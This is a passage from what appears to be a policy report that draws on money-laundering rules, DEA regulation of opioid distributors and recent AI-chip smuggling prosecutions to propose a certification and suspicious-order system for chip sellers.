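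*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) looks for a causal effect on crime using country reviews by FATF, the international standard-setter. FATF reviews each country about once every ten years and largely fixes the order in advance, so a country's turn does not depend on a recent change in its economy. Countries make most of their improvements in the three years after a review. The paper matches each reviewed country with five similar countries that were not under review at the time, and compares them from two years before the review to four years after it.

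Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31% in the reviewed countries relative to the others. The researchers found no measurable effect on corruption, fraud or human trafficking, and no significant change in retail drug prices, overdoses or drug treatment. Trade with other countries fell by 3.7%, which they attribute to the cost of compliance, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%.

The increase in detected cases could come from better bank reports or from police and prosecutors working harder while FATF was watching. The lack of an effect on crime is also hard to interpret because crime statistics are unreliable, four years may be too short, and criminals can move their money to a country with weaker rules. Better detection can also make recorded crime rise while actual crime falls.

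Fracassi and colleagues cite one study with more direct evidence of deterrence. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2020) found that stricter enforcement in Colombia reduced criminals' deposits, but that banks then lent less to unrelated businesses. Keeping criminals' money out of banks may not stop the crimes that produce it, since criminals can use cash or other channels.

Pol is therefore right that governments have not shown that the rules reduce crime, but the 0.1% figure does not prove that the rules have no effect. There is much stronger evidence that bank reports help investigators build cases.

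### An experiment with 21 invented customers

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested customer checks by writing to company-formation firms and posing as customers. These firms set up and sell shell companies, sometimes within hours and for a few hundred dollars. FATF's standards require governments to make sure the authorities can trace such companies to their real owners. If the firm that sells a company never asks who the buyer is, the authorities may have no way to find out.

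In the first round, around 2010 and 2011, the researchers used Google searches to find 3,773 firms in more than 170 countries and territories. Of these, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 505 in offshore financial centres and 1,039 in developing countries (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). The researchers sent 7,146 emails under 21 false identities. Each came from a supposed consultant who wanted to limit legal liability, pay less tax and keep the business confidential. The consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

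If a firm did not reply within about a week, the researchers wrote again. They approached each firm twice, at least three months apart to make the experiment harder to notice. They classed each outcome as no reply, refusal, compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. The main test was whether the firm asked for government photo identification, usually a copy of a passport.

Sharman (2014) reports in *Global Shell Games* that about half the replies did not ask for certified photo identification, and a quarter did not ask for any photo identification.

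The researchers also varied the emails at random to see what changed firms' behaviour. Some customers came from countries with a high risk of corruption, some seemed to pose a risk of terrorist financing, and some offered to pay extra if the firm would waive its identity checks. Other emails mentioned the international rules. Firms mostly treated obviously risky customers much like safe ones, though they were warier of possible terrorist financing. Offers of extra money reduced compliance (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2014, *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*). Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply, but also less likely to comply. Mentioning the international rules had no significant effect overall, but American firms did react when an email falsely claimed that the IRS enforced them.

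Surprisingly, firms in tax havens followed the standard much more closely than firms in OECD countries, and firms in developing countries did at least as well as those in rich ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, found the same pattern among 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Compliance was also almost unrelated to FATF's rating of each country's rules on the subject.

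A likely explanation is that rich countries pressed tax havens to tighten their rules while doing less at home. Findley and colleagues note that by 2010 many offshore centres had stricter laws on paper than most large economies. In many places, anyone could form and sell companies without supervision.

In the experiment, the researchers saw only what firms asked for by email, and some firms might have asked for more before completing a sale. Others may have been suspicious and ignored the emails, which would make firms look more careless than they were. The researchers think few firms did this, since outright refusals hardly varied with the customer's apparent risk.

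They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches to a larger pool of firms. Many countries had tightened their rules on company ownership by then, but the early results showed no improvement and possibly a decline.

### Banks that drop risky customers

A bank can avoid the cost of checking a difficult customer by turning that customer away. Ten of the 11 institutions that GAO studied limited their products, customers or locations partly to reduce compliance costs. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and firms that send migrants' wages home. One small bank decided against opening a branch near a college because it would have had to monitor many international students.

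GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks in the Mexican border region (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. In a later GAO survey, 40 of 86 banks with money-transmitter customers had closed at least one such customer's account for similar reasons between 2014 and 2016. Some of those customers had not supplied the information the bank needed, which is a good reason to close an account. But banks also said that compliance costs made these customers unprofitable and that the customers attracted more attention from regulators.

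Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter's review, reports that financial institutions commonly cut ties with low-income countries to reduce their risk. Levi notes that people seldom explicitly link such closures to any reduction in crime. A criminal who loses an account may open another elsewhere, while an honest money-transfer firm may have to raise its prices or close.

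One credit union in GAO's sample kept its money services customers and charged them a monthly fee to cover some of the extra work, including visits to their premises.

### Fewer, larger and physical orders

The most expensive report in GAO's sample cost $17,773, which is 0.07% of the $25.6 million chip order described earlier. A chip seller could spend 80 hours on every order of that size without much effect on the order's price. But small resellers would probably still bear a heavier burden, as small banks do, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training and software.

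Over-reporting should be a smaller problem than in banking. Nvidia's annual revenue is equivalent to roughly 8,400 orders of this size. If sellers reported one in ten, BIS would receive 840 reports a year, about as many suspicious activity reports as FinCEN receives in an hour and a half. Many actual orders are smaller, so the number would be higher, but a modest team could still read every report. BIS could still end up with too many reports if it punished sellers for every missed one or set a low order threshold and never revised it.

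Chip sellers are more likely than banks to repeat the mistake of dropping whole groups of customers. A reseller that risks losing its certificate over one bad sale could refuse every young company in Malaysia, including honest ones. An inspection fee like the credit union's would give resellers a reason to check such customers instead of rejecting them. A buyer placing a $25.6 million order could easily pay for a site visit.

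The shell-company experiment may be the best guide to how resellers would behave without supervision. Many resellers, like formation firms, are small, deal with foreign buyers by email and earn money only if they make the sale. A reseller has more at stake on a multimillion-dollar order and more time to check it, but it also has more to gain from not asking questions. The results suggest that BIS should not expect a list of red flags to change sellers' behavior much unless it tests whether they use the list. BIS should also not assume that resellers in California are more careful than those in Kuala Lumpur.

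Fines may not deter the largest sellers. The studies that Nazzari and Reuter reviewed found that big money-laundering fines, if anything, raised banks' share prices, perhaps because investors had feared worse. A cap on exports, like the growth cap on TD, would be harder for a chip company's shareholders to ignore.

It is less clear whether the weak evidence on deterrence carries over to chip sales. Criminals can move money through cash, property or foreign banks, but smugglers who want the best American chips must get them from a supply that starts with a few designers. Checks at the point of sale could therefore restrict smugglers more than bank checks restrict launderers, if they also cover resellers and used equipment. Mistakes would be harder to undo, though, because nobody can freeze a server after delivery, whereas stolen money can sometimes be frozen after a transfer. In fiscal 2025,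 FinCEN's partners froze half of the $362.6 million in stolen funds reported to its rapid response programme.

BIS would be more likely than bank regulators to find out whether its rules worked. Nobody can count the world's criminal money, but chips have serial numbers, and sellers would record where each chip went. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen sites and found 3% of the chips missing, BIS would have a reasonable estimate of diversion from approved sites and could repeat the count a year later to see whether diversion had fallen.

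## How the United States licenses distributors of controlled drugs

Certification for chip sellers most resembles the system that governs controlled drugs, such as the opioid painkillers oxycodone and hydrocodone. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers every company that distributes these drugs. The companies sell a physical product, must watch for customers who may be diverting it, and can lose their registration if they don't. The system was decades old when the opioid epidemic began, yet it let many pharmacies buy opioids in bulk for the black market.

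### Registration, quotas and inspections

Doctors, pharmacies, importers, manufacturers and distributors must register with the DEA before they handle controlled drugs. The agency has about 1.7 million registrants, according to the *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Registered companies sell to one another until the drugs reach a pharmacy or practitioner who supplies the patient. The DEA calls this a closed system and treats any transaction outside it as diversion. The chain rule described earlier would create a similar system for chips, but the seller would do most of the verification of an end user, whereas the government registers each pharmacy.

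A distributor keeps its registration only if its operations are consistent with the public interest. According to *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, the DEA considers the company's controls against diversion, its compliance with state law, any drug convictions, its past experience, and anything else relevant to public health and safety.

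The DEA inspects new distributors before it registers them and again within a year. After that, it fully inspects them every three to five years. If it finds minor faults, it can send a letter of admonition. For more serious ones, it can negotiate an agreement with the company or issue an order to show cause, which starts the process of revoking the registration. The company can keep trading during that process. If the public is in imminent danger, the DEA can issue an immediate suspension order, and the company must stop at once.

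The agency also sets an annual quota for the total amount of each of the most tightly controlled drugs that manufacturers can make. BIS has no equivalent power over the total number of AI chips.

About 1,100 manufacturers and distributors report their transactions to a central database, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). DEA staff can use it to see how much oxycodone a pharmacy has bought from all its suppliers, while each supplier's own records show only what that supplier sold.

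### What a distributor must do with a suspicious order

DEA regulations require distributors to design and operate a system that identifies suspicious orders, and to report those orders to the agency. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious activity, but a drug distributor still has the goods when it notices a suspicious order.

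After reporting an order, the distributor must either refuse to ship it or investigate and ship only if it determines that diversion is unlikely. The DEA set out this second duty in a 2007 decision against another distributor.

The Masters case shows what an adequate investigation involves. Masters Pharmaceutical, which supplied pharmacies across the country, paid $500,000 in 2009 to settle allegations that it had not reported orders from rogue internet pharmacies. It then built a monitoring system in which a computer program set each pharmacy's limit for a drug at its highest monthly total in the previous six months. The program held any order that took the pharmacy over that limit within 30 days, as well as orders that came unusually often or at unusual times.

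Employees were then supposed to phone the pharmacy for an explanation and verify it independently. They also had to get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the most recent month, because a pharmacy that sells mostly controlled drugs may be supplying addicts or dealers.

On hundreds of occasions, Masters' employees neither reported a held order nor completed these steps. They deleted some orders and reduced others until the program no longer held them. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and Masters did not get the homes' names or ask how many residents they had. Another said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and Masters did not ask what kind of medicine they practised. That pharmacy also paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, so it was unclear how it could make a profit. Employees often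 noted that they were filling an order "with reservation", but did not report the order.

Masters argued that a held order became suspicious only after an employee had investigated it and found it suspicious. An administrative judge at the DEA largely agreed, reasoning that the company had to report only orders it found likely to be diverted. The head of the agency disagreed, because suspicion requires much less evidence than likelihood, and revoked the company's registration. The appeals court upheld the revocation in June 2017, ruling that a held order counts as suspicious unless the distributor dispels the suspicion.

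A distributor that reports an order and refuses to fill it does not have to investigate. To clear the order instead, it must document the customer's explanation, verify it, look further if other information contradicts it, and resolve every red flag. However, the revocation rested on the failure to report, so the court did not decide whether the DEA's reading of the duty to investigate before shipping was too broad.

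A weakness in the program itself was that releasing an order above a pharmacy's limit raised the limit for the following months. For example, if a pharmacy had a limit of 10,000 tablets a month and an employee released an order that took its total to 12,000, the new limit would be 12,000. A patient buyer could therefore raise the limit step by step, and the company's investigations were the only protection against this.

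The U.S. Department of Justice obtained stricter terms from another distributor, Rochester Drug Cooperative. A senior compliance officer at the company must approve in writing any decision that a flagged order is not suspicious, and the company must tell an independent monitor whenever it fills an order above a customer's threshold.

### McKesson's 16 reports

McKesson, one of the largest US drug distributors, paid a civil penalty of $13.25 million in 2008 over similar failures and designed a new compliance programme. The government later alleged that McKesson had not fully followed the programme. In Colorado, the company processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*. All 16 concerned a single episode involving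 a customer McKesson had recently dropped.

In the 2017 settlement, McKesson agreed to pay $150 million, more than 11 times the earlier penalty. It also agreed to suspend sales of controlled drugs from distribution centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida for several years, in stages, and to hire an independent monitor. Like the cap on TD Bank's growth, the suspensions restricted a company that regulators could hardly have shut down.

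McKesson and Masters each settled with the government, wrote a monitoring procedure and then failed to follow it. Like TD Bank's examiners, an official who read only the written procedures would have missed the problem.

### How the DEA lost the reports

While distributors were reporting too little, the DEA was allowing manufacturers to make much more oxycodone. It raised the quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 kilograms in 2013, enough for more than 5 billion 30-milligram tablets. The agency did not make a large cut until 2017, when it reduced the quota to 101,500 kilograms.

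Opioid overdose deaths are a poor measure of how distributors performed. They rose from nearly 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 in 2017, but heroin and illicit fentanyl, which never passed through the closed system, caused many of the later deaths. A presidential commission noted a hypothesis that some users had turned to those drugs because prescription opioids had become scarcer and more expensive.

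The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined how the DEA used its powers between fiscal 2010 and 2017. It found that the DEA's database of suspicious order reports, created in 2008, held reports from only eight of the roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors that had to file them. Those eight had agreed with the DEA to report to headquarters. The others sent their reports to local offices, as the regulations required, and nobody entered these in the database. When the auditors asked several local offices for the reports, staff could not find them. One manager called the database a "joke", and local offices had no access to it until 2017.

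Nobody knows how many useful warnings the DEA lost, because the reports are missing. The regulations also did not require companies to explain why an order was suspicious, so some reports may have been of little use even to officials who read them.

ARCOS had better coverage but was slow. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA often had to wait a year for complete data. An official who prepared lists of suspect buyers said the DEA could not identify problems that emerged in 2018 until 2019. The database also left out several opioids, including tramadol, which medical examiners in Florida had detected in 949 overdose deaths.

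The DEA's vetting of pharmacies was also weak. Only two of its field divisions routinely investigated new pharmacy applicants, and the others relied on a state licence. If an applicant did not disclose past misconduct, the DEA generally did not look for it. A company that bought an incorporated pharmacy could take over its registration without telling the agency. Anyone who lost a registration could apply again the next day, and one doctor did so successfully after moving to another state.

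The DEA reduced its use of its strongest sanction, the immediate suspension order, from 59 orders in fiscal 2011 to six in fiscal 2017. Part of the decline followed the end of two large operations against suppliers in Florida. Officials also became more cautious after a judge in 2012 temporarily blocked a suspension of the distributor Cardinal Health and criticised the agency's evidence, though the judge later let the suspension go ahead. Most of the decline came before 2016, when Congress made these orders harder to obtain. In ordinary revocation cases, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to decide after receiving a judge's recommendation, and the registrant could keep trading in the meantime.

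Congress wrote standards for suspicious orders into law in 2018, and DEA officials told the auditors that they were revising the regulations so that all reports would go to headquarters. In May 2023 the DEA found that the distributor Morris & Dickson had failed to investigate or report potentially thousands of suspicious opioid orders. The company agreed to forfeit $19 million and accept five years of heightened reporting, the DEA (2024) announced. It had earlier settled for $22 million after investigators identified more than 12,000 allegedly suspicious pharmacy orders, according to Drug Topics.

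### The settlement with three distributors

The most detailed attempt to repair the system came from the states. McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, according to the Congressional Research Service, and to change how they supervise pharmacies. The *New Jersey Consent Judgement* (2022) records that they admitted no wrongdoing. *Injunctive Relief* (2022), a part of the agreement, sets out the new duties, most of which last ten years.

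Before selling controlled drugs to a new pharmacy, a distributor must interview the pharmacist in charge and obtain a completed questionnaire. The pharmacy must name its other distributors and disclose whether any of them has cut it off. The distributor must check the answers against outside sources where feasible, and it cannot begin sales until any red flags are resolved.

Distributors then set a threshold for each type of drug at each pharmacy, mainly using statistical models that account for the pharmacy's size, its past orders and the orders of similar pharmacies nearby. This makes it harder for a buyer to raise its own limit gradually. Distributors must keep the thresholds secret and cannot warn a pharmacy that it is approaching one.

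The DEA gives distributors a choice after they report an order as suspicious, but the settlement bars the three distributors from shipping any order they report. Each report must also give a specific reason, and a phrase such as "order is of unusual size" is not enough without further detail.

Several terms address the conflict between sales and compliance. Sales staff cannot set thresholds or decide the pay of compliance staff, and no bonus can depend solely on sales of controlled drugs. If the compliance department drops a customer, the company must make sure the salesperson's pay does not fall as a result.

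The companies hire an independent monitor to review how they identify red flags and set thresholds. The monitor reports each year and can propose changes. McKesson's first settlement apparently lacked this regular outside review, since the Justice Department described the 2017 monitor as the first of its kind.

Blocking orders can harm patients. In a public comment to the California State Board of Pharmacy, one commenter complains that secret thresholds have harmed the supply of controlled drugs, including buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The commenter says that a distributor must stop supplying all controlled drugs to a pharmacy that exceeds one threshold. The settlement is narrower, since it forbids shipping the reported order and sets separate limits for different drugs. AmerisourceBergen's *Injunctive Relief Terms Joint Customer Letter* (2022) also describes blocking the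 orders that exceed a threshold. But a cautious distributor might cut off more than it has to, and a patient who needs the medicine cannot easily wait.

### A clearinghouse for sales data

A pharmacy can stay below every distributor's threshold by dividing its purchases among them, because none of them can see its total.

The settlement therefore created a clearinghouse, an independent database that combines the three companies' sales. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022) asks for data daily or nearly as often, including the date, drug, quantity and customer for each sale. A distributor can see a pharmacy's total purchases but not how much each competitor sold. State officials can search the full database. Distributors must also report, within five business days, any pharmacy they have dropped or refused over diversion concerns,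 so that the other distributors can take this into account.

In a later phase, the clearinghouse could set thresholds itself and tell distributors to hold or block an order before shipment. The decision would then belong to an organization that can see the total and earns nothing from the sale. But any of the three distributors can opt out of that phase.

The companies agreed to contribute $7.5 million a year for two years and $3 million a year for the next eight, with extra charges for the later phase. The annual contributions total $39 million, less than 0.2% of the maximum settlement payment.

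The panel had planned to open the clearinghouse on 1 November 2023, but it was late. Cencora's *Helping combat the opioid epidemic*, which gives figures for September 2024, describes the company as still working with a vendor to implement it in fiscal 2025. The clearinghouse also starts with only three distributors, so a pharmacy could avoid it by buying from others. The states promised to seek wider participation through later settlements. A government agency that certified every seller could make participation a condition of the certificate.

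### Applying the drug rules to chips

Pooled data would help catch smugglers who split their orders among resellers. If BIS recorded every sale centrally and told resellers each buyer's total, a reseller could see that a small order was part of a large one. As in the clearinghouse, the reseller would not need to learn its competitors' names or prices.

Adding up a pharmacy's purchases is easy because each pharmacy has a DEA registration number. Chip buyers have no such number, so BIS would have to assign each buyer one and link it to the beneficial owner. The accuracy of the totals would depend on the sellers' ownership checks. BIS would also need the data quickly. The buyer in the earlier example shipped its servers to Shenzhen after five months, so with a record that took a year to complete, like ARCOS, BIS would see the pattern too late.

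Statistical thresholds would help less, for the same reason that bank-style monitoring would: many chip buyers have no earlier orders for comparison.

Certified sellers should have to hold suspicious orders as well as report them. The settlement's ban on shipping reported orders is a better model than the DEA's general rule, which lets the company that profits from the sale decide whether to ship. BIS could review the seller's evidence and release the order if satisfied, but it would need a deadline, perhaps 20 working days, so that honest buyers did not wait indefinitely. Delaying a server order costs money but does much less harm than delaying a prescription, so BIS can accept more false alarms than the DEA can.

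None of this would help if BIS treated the reports as the DEA did. Every report should go into one database with a stated reason, and a named official should have to record BIS's response. BIS should also look for sellers that report too little. McKesson's 16 reports on 1.6 million orders were good reason to inspect its files. Comparing reports with orders would work for a large distributor, but a reseller with 20 orders a year might honestly have nothing to report, so BIS would have to examine a sample of its sales instead.

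The DEA's experience also suggests that a certificate should lapse when a reseller changes owners, and that the owners and managers of a company that loses its certificate should have to wait before applying again under any name. BIS would also need to be able to suspend a reseller within days when it had strong evidence of diversion. Otherwise, a dishonest reseller could keep shipping servers until its case was decided, which took the DEA 302 days on average.

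## Criminal cases against chip sellers and resellers

Since late 2025, US prosecutors have brought several cases against people who allegedly smuggled AI chips to China. In some, the sellers' own staff allegedly took part. In others, front companies deceived sellers that prosecutors have not accused of anything. Indictments and criminal complaints are only accusations, and a guilty plea is an admission of only the defendant's own crimes.

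### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The indictment charges them with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

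The buyer of record was a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls "Company-1". According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to place the orders, and false documents presented the firm as the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its Taiwan facilities, then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send them there.

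Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The March announcement quantifies diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. At the Johor example's price of $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 1,275 servers in roughly three weeks. They would need nearly 13 megawatts before cooling, above the ten megawatts at which BIS now recommends extra scrutiny of a data centre.

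*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, describes how Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases. The leases made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

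For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real machines, which had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies again, and surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

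EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, which is probably this one. At the same assumed price, they would cost about $840 million. A cloud company earns nothing from servers in boxes, so a warehouse full of them should have worried an inspector even if every serial number matched.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment. It adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly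 used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. One of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro either, and they describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the company blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. Its independent directors opened an investigation that also covers its wider trade compliance programme. However, BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so Super Micro could still face questions about what its senior staff knew.

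In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China, according to PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

### The contractor's guilty plea

Reports from October 2026 describe two different men, one indicted and one convicted, but can be mistaken for conflicting accounts of a single server-smuggling case. On 1 October, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on a new indictment that has no stated connection with Super Micro. On 8 October, Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan.

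Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Three match the conspiracy charges from March, and the fourth concerns obstruction of justice. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023.

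Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish who else took part. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang and Shao are fugitives. The claims about removed holds, false leases and a friendly auditor remain allegations that the accused have not admitted.

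### What certification would have changed at Super Micro

If those allegations are true, the best chance to stop the scheme came when the compliance team first held a shipment. At present, a company can place a hold and lift it without anyone outside the company knowing. Under a certification program with suspicious order reports, Super Micro would have had to report the hold to BIS and could not have shipped until BIS released the order. Liaw and Chang would then have had to deceive officials as well as their colleagues.

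BIS would also need a rule about who inside the company can lift a hold. Liaw's job in business development was to win sales. The opioid settlement prevents sales staff at the three drug distributors from setting order thresholds, and a similar rule for chip sellers would bar sales executives from deciding on holds or choosing auditors. The person who approved each sale would have to sign a written reason, so investigators could later see who had overruled whom.

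The site check might have exposed the false leases before any servers left. A lease is easy to forge, but it names a building, and Super Micro could have phoned the building's owner, as the reseller does in the Johor example. This would fail if the owner was part of the scheme or if the caller worked for Chang.

The certification scheme outlined earlier also applies after delivery, when the seller must obtain proof within a month that the chips are on site. For the servers sold by mid-May 2025, Super Micro would have needed that proof by about mid-June. Its audit took place in August and the government's inspection in December. An earlier check would have left less time to build replicas, but replicas would still have fooled an inspector who only counted boxes. A replica cannot run a program or draw as much power as a real server, so the seller should have to see the machines working.

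Asking about the source of the money might have led to Shao, who allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers. The indictment includes a photograph of him with Liaw while visiting Super Micro's California office in or around January 2025. A compliance officer who knew about the visit could have asked what a Chinese electronics executive had to do with a Southeast Asian customer's orders. Super Micro's block on Megaspeed could not replace such questions, because it would stop only the orders that staff could connect to Megaspeed.

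BIS would presumably also look at a seller's record before certifying it. Gerut (2026) reports in Fortune that Super Micro had broken export-control rules before these allegations. BIS would be unlikely to refuse such a large server maker a certificate over an earlier violation, but it could require closer audits.

Even so, certification relies on the seller's staff to carry out the checks, and this scheme allegedly included a board member. If the compliance team had been too frightened or too busy to place the first hold, the orders would have had complete files and no suspicious order report, and BIS would have had to find the problem through its own audits.

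### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

The best-documented small reseller is Hao Global, a Houston company owned by Alan Hao Hsu. On 10 October 2025, Hsu and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The government announced the pleas in December as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing scheduled for February 2026.

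According to court documents, the total was more than 7,000 chips. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that Chinese buyers sent Hsu business leads and paid through shell companies, and that money reached him through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructed the orders from court papers. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, so the order included as many as 480. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the baseboards were for an end user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November, a courier collected the goods from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and took them to New York, then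 flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

The second order was larger, at $55.6 million for 300 baseboards carrying 2,400 chips. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. This time, Hsu said the end user was an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo and Hsu agreed to split the order into three transactions. BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February. CyberScoop reports that the shipping information for that shipment was incorrect.

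The smugglers then moved their work to warehouses around New York. According to the complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT company there, workers covered Nvidia's labels with ones for a fake brand, "SANDKYAN". The group allegedly declared the boards as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, probably on their way to China. Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, is accused of organising people to inspect the relabelled goods and of helping to plan false stories for the authorities. Gong and Yuan have both pleaded not guilty.

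BIS learned of one of the warehouses in May 2025 from a source it has not identified. Agents quietly removed the chips. The smugglers believed thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled.

Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made an ordinary domestic sale and that Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part. Lenovo also had a weaker legal duty than an exporter, because the first sale was supposedly between two American companies for use in the United States.

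Certification would have given Lenovo much more to do. Hao Global said the chips were for somebody else, so it would have needed a reseller's certificate under the chain rule. BIS could have refused one to a shell company with no staff or trading history. If Hsu had obtained a certificate anyway, Lenovo could have repeated the end-user check by contacting the American company directly, and BIS might require such repeat checks for large orders. An order for bare baseboards gives the seller another reason to check, because the boards are useless until somebody builds them into servers.

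For the January order, the bank records would have been the most revealing evidence. The deposit was under 3% of the price and matched a payment that had arrived from Hong Kong two days earlier. Lenovo could have asked Hao Global how it would fund a $55.6 million purchase and requested its recent bank statements. The statements would have led to Fortune Global, though not necessarily to the company behind it. On paper, one person owns all of Fortune Global. The Wire China found that its website registration used an email address belonging to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company, and that one of its suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary. A seller that relied on the Hong Kong companies register would have missed the link to Shengda.

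Even if those checks had failed, a check after delivery would have found the first 480 chips missing by December 2024, the month before Hao Global's second order. Without such a check, Lenovo had no particular reason to distrust a customer that had paid for its first order.

More than one seller supplied the warehouses. In two cases, a vendor in Massachusetts, rather than Hsu, sent pallets of Nvidia chips bound for the New Jersey warehouse. Neither seller could see the other's deliveries, but an official with a central record of sales and addresses might have asked why a warehouse was collecting AI chips. Certification would have been little use once the boards had new labels and false customs descriptions, because by then the government depended on a tip and its own agents.

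On the day prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, but a later policy change does not make earlier unlicensed exports legal.

### The Florida estate agency that sold no property

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Ho and Li controlled the front company, Janford Realtor of Tampa, which had never taken part in a property deal despite its name, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

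The indictment describes four export attempts. In the first two, the group allegedly exported 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

One of the two Tampa defendants has since pleaded guilty to export violations, as Axelbank (2026) reported on 8 December 2026 in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*. The plea does not prove the charges against the other three defendants, including the allegation that Raymond knew where the chips were going.

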